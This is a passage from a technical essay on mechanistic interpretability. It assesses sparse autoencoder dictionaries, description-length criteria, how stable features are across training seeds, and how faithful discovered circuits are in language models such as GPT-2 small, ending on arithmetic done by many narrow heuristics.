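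f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into f, a list with one strength for each dictionary entry, and the function σ makes sure that no strength is negative and most are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The b terms are fixed offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

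‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or size of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the few largest strengths.

Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "blue" with direction (1, 0), one for "square" with direction (0, 1), and one for "blue square" with direction (0.71, 0.71). The activation (3, 3) can be described as 3 of "blue" plus 3 of "square", or as about 4.24 of "blue square". Both descriptions have almost no error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower for the single entry, whether it counts active entries (one against two) or adds up their strengths (4.24 against 6). The choice therefore comes from the assumption that fewer active features make a better explanation, not from anything about the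 network. That assumption is reasonable up to a point, since most properties are absent from most text.

### Larger dictionaries and split features

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate a consequence of the assumption. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries can describe every combination, with two entries active at a time. A dictionary of nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour separately from shape.

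In language models, an entry from a small dictionary often turns into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became separate entries for letters, digits and encoded characters. Some of these new distinctions are informative, but not all are. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) mentions a case with dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. In the limit, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation in its training data, which would make it a lookup table with only one entry active at a time.

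Sparsity therefore can't determine how many features a network has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the width of the dictionary as a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features.

### Counting bits instead

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting bits. They imagine sending activations to a friend who has the dictionary, to within some agreed error. The sender has to say which entries are active and how strongly. If L of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

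L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The table below uses this formula with B = 7. The active counts are invented, and all five dictionaries are assumed to reconstruct the activations equally well.

| Entries in the dictionary | Active at once | Bits per active entry | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 19 | 1,140 |
| 16,384 | 45 | 21 | 945 |
| 65,536 | 42 | 23 | 966 |
| 262,144 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |

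The number of active entries keeps falling as the dictionary grows, but the total message length is lowest at 16,384 entries. Each time the dictionary quadruples, identifying each active entry takes two more bits. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 entries would shorten the message only if the active count fell to 41 or fewer.

The friend also needs a copy of the dictionary. With 768 numbers per entry and eight bits per number, 16,384 entries take about 100 million bits. That adds a tenth of a bit per token over a billion tokens, but about 1,000 bits per token over 100,000 tokens. For the shorter text, the dictionary with 4,096 entries becomes the best choice, at about 1,390 bits per token against 1,950 for the larger one. So even by this criterion, the "right" number of features depends on how much text the description has to cover and how much error the sender and the friend accept.

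The formula gives 1,405 bits per token for a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active at once. Sending the 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D, but their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder's message is still the shortest. The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat, as they acknowledge, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

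They also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, using settings that all gave the same error. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained near-copies of whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained strokes that several digits share. That is encouraging, since most people would call strokes the parts of a digit. But the experiment used images rather than a network's activations, so it couldn't test whether the entries matched anything a network uses.

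### When to combine two features

The same approach gives a rule for feature splitting. Suppose a network represents two yes-or-no properties, A and B. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average. To compare lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues charge each entry its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

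which is the average number of bits needed to say whether an entry that is active with probability p is active this time.

Adding a combined entry for A and B shortens the description when they occur together often enough. Suppose each occurs 10% of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time, and the two-entry version is shorter (0.938 bits against 0.954). If they occur together 8% of the time, the three-entry version is shorter (0.685 bits against 0.938).

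However, this rule does not always keep independent properties apart. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the same calculation gives 5.51 bits for the six separate entries and 4.53 for the nine combined ones, even though colour and shape are independent. This is because it counts the bits for each entry separately, without accounting for the fact that a red shape can't also be blue. A code that did so would take log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits with either dictionary, and the six entries would give a shorter total only because their dictionary takes fewer bits to send. The ranking therefore depends on the code as well as on the dictionary.

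Description length breaks some ties between sparse codes that represent an activation equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several such codes can exist even when the dictionary is fixed. The forum post *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* gives an example. If a dictionary's third entry equals the second minus three times the first, then "1 of the first plus 1 of the second" and "4 of the first plus 1 of the third" are the same activation, with two active entries each. The 1-and-1 version is shorter if the first entry has a strength of 1 more often than a strength of 4, because a good encoding uses fewer bits for common values.

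The post also gives a real case from Gemma 2, a language model from Google. One version of an activation had labels about symbols, and the other had a label about expressing inability. The multiplier was 0.01 instead of 3, so the second and third entries were almost the same direction. The mismatch in labels looks more like a failure of the automatic labelling than a real conflict between explanations.

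Ayonrinde and colleagues train many autoencoders and use description length only to choose among them afterwards. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds a version of description length into training, with separate penalties for the error, the strengths and each dictionary entry used.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Even if everyone agreed on a size, two autoencoders of that size might not find the same features. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and changed only the seed. They paired up the entries to make the total similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared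 if the encoders and decoders gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

Only 42% of the entries were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single run probably misses features that a person would recognise. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, since Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap shrank with larger dictionaries, grew with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders that penalise the entries' strengths than for those that keep only the largest few.

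A larger study makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features, those that almost never reappeared, mattered much less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many of them, to allow for how rarely they are active, still damaged the predictions less than removing stable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

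Some of the instability may arise only because autoencoders divide up the same space differently. Suppose one run describes a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another run uses those directions turned by 60 degrees. No direction from one run has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction from the other, so the runs share no features by the 0.7 standard, yet both span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, where the unstable features differed from run to run but spanned largely the same regions.

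More data helps, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on less data with references trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. In one Gemma 2 setting, however, only 2% of features closely matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that the features are the right ones. The paper also proves that the features converge under four conditions, but the proof can't settle whether the best solutions all contain the same features, because that is one of the conditions.

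### Whether the entries are basic units

Leask and colleagues ask whether dictionary entries could be basic units, which would require the dictionary to be complete and its entries indivisible. To test completeness, they moved entries from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries into one with 768. They found that 657 of the larger dictionary's entries, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it was incomplete.

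One way to test whether a dictionary's entries are indivisible is to train a second autoencoder on their directions. For a dictionary with 49,152 entries, this broke an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts are far from a full account of the entries. The experiment also doesn't show that the network represents Einstein by combining these parts.

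### What the dictionaries leave out

Every dictionary reconstructs activations with some error, and even a small error can make the network perform much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the activations of a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation.

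The damage also builds up across layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced parts of a four-layer language model with transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation instead of its activations. Replacing one layer raised the model's prediction loss by 0.13 to 0.19, while replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Transcoders trained together did better, raising it by as little as 0.32. This improved their behavioural faithfulness without making them mechanistically faithful, because the later transcoders had learned to compensate for the errors of the earlier ones. On clean inputs, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2.

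Missing features explain part of the error. Some of it may also arise because some features need more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 dictionary entries that traces out a circle for the days of the week. No single direction can represent a circle, so an ordinary dictionary has to cover it with several entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that this works well when a small, fixed group of entries spans the space containing the shape and the encoder picks that group every time.

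Each dictionary entry can instead be a block of several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares blocks with single directions by description length, counting bits for the active blocks, the values within them, the remaining error and the dictionary. For activations from DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Here, using description length corrects the original method's assumption that each entry is a single direction, because the total includes the bits for the error that single directions leave.

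The features found by block dictionaries still depend on the random seed. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained ten block dictionaries on the same data. A single block almost always recovered shapes such as spheres and helices, but other shapes appeared with some seeds and not others.

### Splitting up the weights

Activations are the results of a network's calculations, so even a perfect dictionary would leave the calculations unexplained. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting up the weights instead. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component of the weights should hold that fact, even if the component is spread over several layers. Removing the component should not change the network's output when the fact is irrelevant.

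Braun and colleagues require the components to add up to the original weights. Their method also aims to use few components per input and to keep each component simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues later kept both aims. It measures simplicity roughly by the number of directions that a component reads from and writes to. Braun and colleagues present this as minimising the description length of the mechanisms in use. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three small networks with little error, including one network that represented more features than it had units.

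In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues tried a harder test, splitting up a language model with 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 ended up in use and about 205 mattered for a typical token. They also added the requirement that any combination of the unneeded components could be removed, not only all of them at once. This rules out a lookup table with one component per input, because leaving some of the other components switched on would ruin the output.

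The stricter requirement seems to prevent feature splitting. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, as the number available varied from half to four times the original, while the number of active transcoder entries grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is the best evidence so far that a count of parts can reflect the network and not just how many parts the researcher made available.

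The parts themselves may not be unique. Across seeds, the best-matching directions had an average similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for one standard type of transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be a range of equally good ways to split up the weights. Removing "unneeded" components can also change the model's predictions. A short search for the most harmful combination to remove changed them moderately, and a search 16 times as long changed them drastically. With only the needed components left in, the model performed about as well as it had after 12% of its training computation.

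*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component of the weights as a small step in a calculation, linking one feature to another. The component measures how strongly the activation points in the first feature's direction and, if the component matters for that token, writes a proportional amount of the second feature's direction.

### Facts about the network and facts about the method

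A property of the network should not change with the autoencoder's seed or size. The number of dictionary entries does change, so a claim like "this model has 25,000 features" describes the autoencoder rather than the network. Features that reappear in nearly every run come much closer to meeting this standard, as do the regions that the unstable features share. Barez and colleagues still list feature splitting and instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

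Passing the test is not enough. If the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", every run may find "blue square" because every run uses the same penalty. A sensible label adds little evidence, since features from untrained networks can get sensible labels too. A short description shows that the activations have some regularity, but we need interventions to test whether the network uses it.

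When equally short dictionaries disagree, researchers should follow Kelly's rule for ties and suspend judgement about the individual entries. They can still assert what the dictionaries have in common. For example, they can say that the activations lie in a particular plane, since that will still hold with a new seed, but they may have to withdraw a claim that three particular directions are the features after the next run.

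## Small circuits in language models and how well they pass tests

Researchers look for circuits to explain what a language model does with its features. A few small circuits are the best evidence that some language model behaviour has a simple mechanism.

### Induction heads

If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared in a text and "Aunt" appears again, "Sally" is a good guess for the next word. Two attention heads are enough to make this prediction. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's activations, so the activations at "Sally" record that it follows "Aunt". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" uses that record to find "Sally" and copies it to the output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe finding and copying as separate steps, one determining where the head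 attends and the other determining what information it moves. The procedure doesn't depend on the particular words, so it also works on random sequences.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) claimed much more broadly that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Later experiments give the claim some support. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head in three models that were learning artificial sequences from their prompts. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

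These heads also seem to form in a simple way, at least in a small model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task can change its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of those directions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

Induction is a simple mechanism, but results from a larger model suggest that in-context learning, the wider ability it contributes to, may not be. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 79 heads active at the last position of the prompt and replaced the output of the others there. This preserved about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A set of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the intact model, because many of the late heads left out of the set had, on balance,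 been reducing it.

### Picking the right name

The most closely studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They concluded that the model roughly follows a simple three-step method: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

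1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record. They pass it to the heads in the next step, which then avoid the first "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

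The copied record encodes John's position more than his name. When Wang and colleagues patched in a different position at the first step, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Some of these heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Others are backups, which took over the copying when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

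Wang and colleagues measured performance by how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". The whole model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. When they tried this, the share of sentences in which GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

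The explanation also has a large gap because it covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small has layers of ordinary units between its attention layers, and ablating all but the first of these unit layers made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the model, C the circuit and F the average score, here the right name's lead over the wrong one. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K ablated.

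- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every part should matter in at least one situation.

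Faithfulness here is only behavioural. Completeness comes closer to a test of mechanism, because the outputs must keep agreeing after interventions.

These criteria conflict when a model has backup heads and heads that lower its score. Suppose heads A and B back each other up, so the score is 5 with either or both, and head N subtracts 1. The whole model then scores 4.

| Circuit | Score | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Does removing any one head change the score? |
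|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| A and N | 4 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| A, B and N | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

The smallest circuit with the highest score is A alone, which leaves out both the backup, B, and the brake. Requiring faithfulness adds the brake but not the backup. Requiring completeness adds the backup too, but then removing either A or B on its own changes nothing, so one of them seems unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality is still compatible with completeness here, because A matters once B has been removed. A stricter version that removes only one part at a time conflicts with completeness.

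A simpler version of the circuit, without the backup and brake heads, had a smaller faithfulness gap than the full circuit (0.1 versus 0.46), but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed these random tests but failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove. Its completeness gap in that search was up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, and the simpler circuit did about as badly.

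Missing backup heads can sometimes be found and added to a circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that become important only after other heads are removed. It found eight without using information about which heads were the known backups, and adding them to the incomplete circuit cut a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Researchers started with a simple explanation and expanded it when an experiment required them to, as Kelly recommends. But the simpler circuit's excellent faithfulness gave them no reason to run that experiment.

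### Statistical tests of six circuits

An 87% score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the idea that small circuits carry out a model's abilities into statistical tests. Their three strictest tests were:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better.
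- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any one connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand and four that they had discovered in trained ones. The discovered circuits handle induction, the name task, predicting the next variable name in a piece of Python documentation, and "greater-than". In greater-than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

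| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Four layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Disputed |
| Name task | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

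Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the documentation circuit is minimal, which makes its entry disputed. They list the circuit as minimal in their main results, but write in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections are significant.

The circuits that failed the equivalence test failed by wide margins. Two equivalent systems would each beat the other on about half of inputs, but the name circuit beat the model on 24% and the induction circuit on only 3%. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the name circuit, could each be removed on its own without any loss of faithfulness. Some of the name circuit's surplus connections may be backups, which this version of the minimality test counts as unnecessary because it removes connections one at a time.

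The circuits did much better on easier tests. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So researchers had found parts that matter, though not a complete and compact account of the behaviour. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no failure in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

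### What the score depends on

A circuit can't run by itself because its parts need input from the rest of the model, so researchers have to replace the outputs of the parts they remove, which is called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method have large effects on a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

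For the name task, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. Those averages still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to work out which name. With zeros, the circuit would have had to supply that information too. The claim that the circuit does the name task therefore covers only the part of the task that the ablation removes. Shi and colleagues found that when they replaced activations with those from a sentence with different names or dates, removing the whole model hurt performance on the name and greater-than tasks less than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros.

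A standard search also returned markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts, according to work by Méloux and colleagues cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

### Automated search, with and without guarantees

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working back from the output. Automated methods search the model's whole graph of components and connections. ACDC, an early method, removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. This is slow in a large graph, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an activation would change the output. A gradient can be near zero at a connection that matters, if the output responds to large changes but not to tiny ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reduces this problem by also measuring gradients at points between the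 original activation and its replacement. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treat the choice of connections as a single optimisation problem.

None of these methods guarantees anything about the circuit it returns. Two papers from 2026 offer guarantees, but of different kinds.

Anani and colleagues guarantee that small changes to the set of prompts will not change the circuit. They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random selection of the prompts, and keep only the connections that nearly every run finds. Suppose each run leaves out each prompt with probability 60%, and a connection turns up in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaces one prompt, 60% of the runs would have left it out anyway. The replacement can therefore affect at most 40% of the runs, and the connection still turns up in more than 55%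 of them, a majority. With two replacements, up to 64% of the runs could change, so the guarantee covers only one. In general, if p is the probability of leaving out a prompt and τ is the share of runs required, the number of edits covered is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

Leaving out 99% of the prompts each time raises r to 59, but the original set must then be large enough for the search to work on the remaining 1%.

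On GPT-2 small, the stable circuits matched the 100% accuracy of the ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections for the name task and 75% fewer for greater-than. Many of the extra connections seem to have reflected the choice of prompts, so this result favours simple explanations. But the guarantee covers only which connections the search selects, so a certified circuit may still not describe how the model works. On one set of difficult photographs, for example, a whole image model was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%, so the circuits can't be a faithful account of what the model does with those pictures. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own category, so a bias towards that category would raise its score.

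Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee behavioural faithfulness instead. They prove that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. They can prove the same for a whole range of replacement activations, which avoids an arbitrary choice between zeros and averages. Of the circuits found by ordinary sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5% stayed within the set distance throughout the input region, depending on the dataset. All the proven circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. The method is hard to scale, since one circuit in a small image classifier took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. They did not test any language models.

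They also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In an arithmetic version of their example, a model has five parts that compute y, x, −x, y − x and x − y, and it outputs their sum, which is y.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All five parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | y, x, −x |
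| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | x, y − x |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | y |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck on a circuit that sums three parts, y, x and −x. Since x and −x cancel, y would work alone, but removing only one of them breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that stops working if any part or group of parts is removed. Under ordinary tests, parts that act as brakes on the output, like those in GPT-2 small, can violate that condition.

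### Training models to have small circuits

Perhaps circuits in ordinary models are hard to isolate because training does not reward keeping behaviours separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed how models are trained rather than how circuits are found. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. As a result, each unit has only a few connections.

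The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

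One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

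Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is probably the most convincing evidence for these circuits, because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had built into the task.

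Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe doing so as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other type of mark.

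Follow-up results have been mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, unlike the weights in ordinary models. Drori (2026), in the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the circuit search on simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But Drori also found good reasons to distrust the search, which could find circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. One such circuit was meant to predict "is" if the name in the sentence is a man's and "when" if it is a woman's, which makes no sense in the sentences used. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or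 "she".

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model did not use this shortcut, since it gave the right answer 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. The search still often returned circuits that used it, and they got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

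Drori says these results are evidence against the search more than against sparse training. They also come from replacing activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used, though Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. One commenter on the post explains that in a large network, such a search can get misleadingly good results by removing important parts whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter suggests testing for this by removing random or deliberately harmful selections of the supposedly unneeded parts, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with components of the weights.

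A preference for simple circuits can also distort the tools used to find them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders that span several layers, using a toy model whose mechanism is known. These transcoders can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations with the same output. The simplest explanation that fits is therefore only a candidate when a tool searches by size and accuracy, and it needs testing on inputs and interventions that the search did not use.

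### Whether easy tasks explain the record

The tasks with well-known circuits use prompts that follow a narrow template, and the right answer is a single token, often with one obvious wrong answer to compare it with. Changing a word or two in the prompt changes the answer, which gives researchers a natural source of activations to patch in. Researchers could also have proposed a plausible method for solving these tasks before looking inside the model.

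Researchers chose the tasks for these properties. Wang and colleagues picked the name task partly because it has an interpretable algorithm. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again because it is easy to score, can be varied in controlled ways and already has a literature. Gao and colleagues wrote their own 20 tasks, then picked three simple-looking circuits to examine by hand. We therefore can't infer from these studies what share of a language model's behaviour has a small circuit. Researchers have also looked for compact logic in other tasks and found none.

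Selection can't explain the 16-fold difference between sparse and ordinary models, since both had the same tasks. It also doesn't explain why circuits correctly predicted mistakes on doubled names and long lists.

Even on easy tasks, the results get worse as the models get less artificial. In Shi and colleagues' tests, hand-built circuits passed every test, the induction circuit from a two-layer model passed two out of three, and the circuits from GPT-2 small passed none. Six circuits are too few to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. But in a preliminary look at the name task in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name. A fairer estimate would require drawing behaviours at random from ordinary text, fixing the allowed circuit size and error in advance, and publishing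 failures as well as successes.

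## Behaviour built from many narrow rules or stored facts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and found that they add numbers by combining many narrow rules, rather than by following a general procedure, such as the column method taught at school, or recalling memorised answers. Each rule applies to only some sums. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Each rule is simple, but describing the behaviour fully requires a long list of them.

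### Sorting neurons into rules

They ran the model on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component counted as important if the replacement made the right answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, and multiplication needed 20. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where layers of ordinary neurons produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness score of 96% across the four operations.

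For each operation, only about 200 neurons (1.5%) mattered in each layer of the second half of the model, or 3,200 in total. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active, for numbers up to 300, and compared the plots with five types of rule.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
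| Digit pattern | The answer's tens digit is 6 |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several answers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

The researchers found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule, by a fairly loose standard. For example, if a rule covered 1,000 sums, at least 600 of them had to be among the 1,000 that activated the neuron most. The researchers also wrote the list of rule types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a model.

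To see how such rules could produce an answer, take 72 + 92. Suppose that four rules each add one point to every answer they allow. (Real neurons add unequal amounts.)

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 6 | Even | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 162 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 169 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 154 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
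| 264 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

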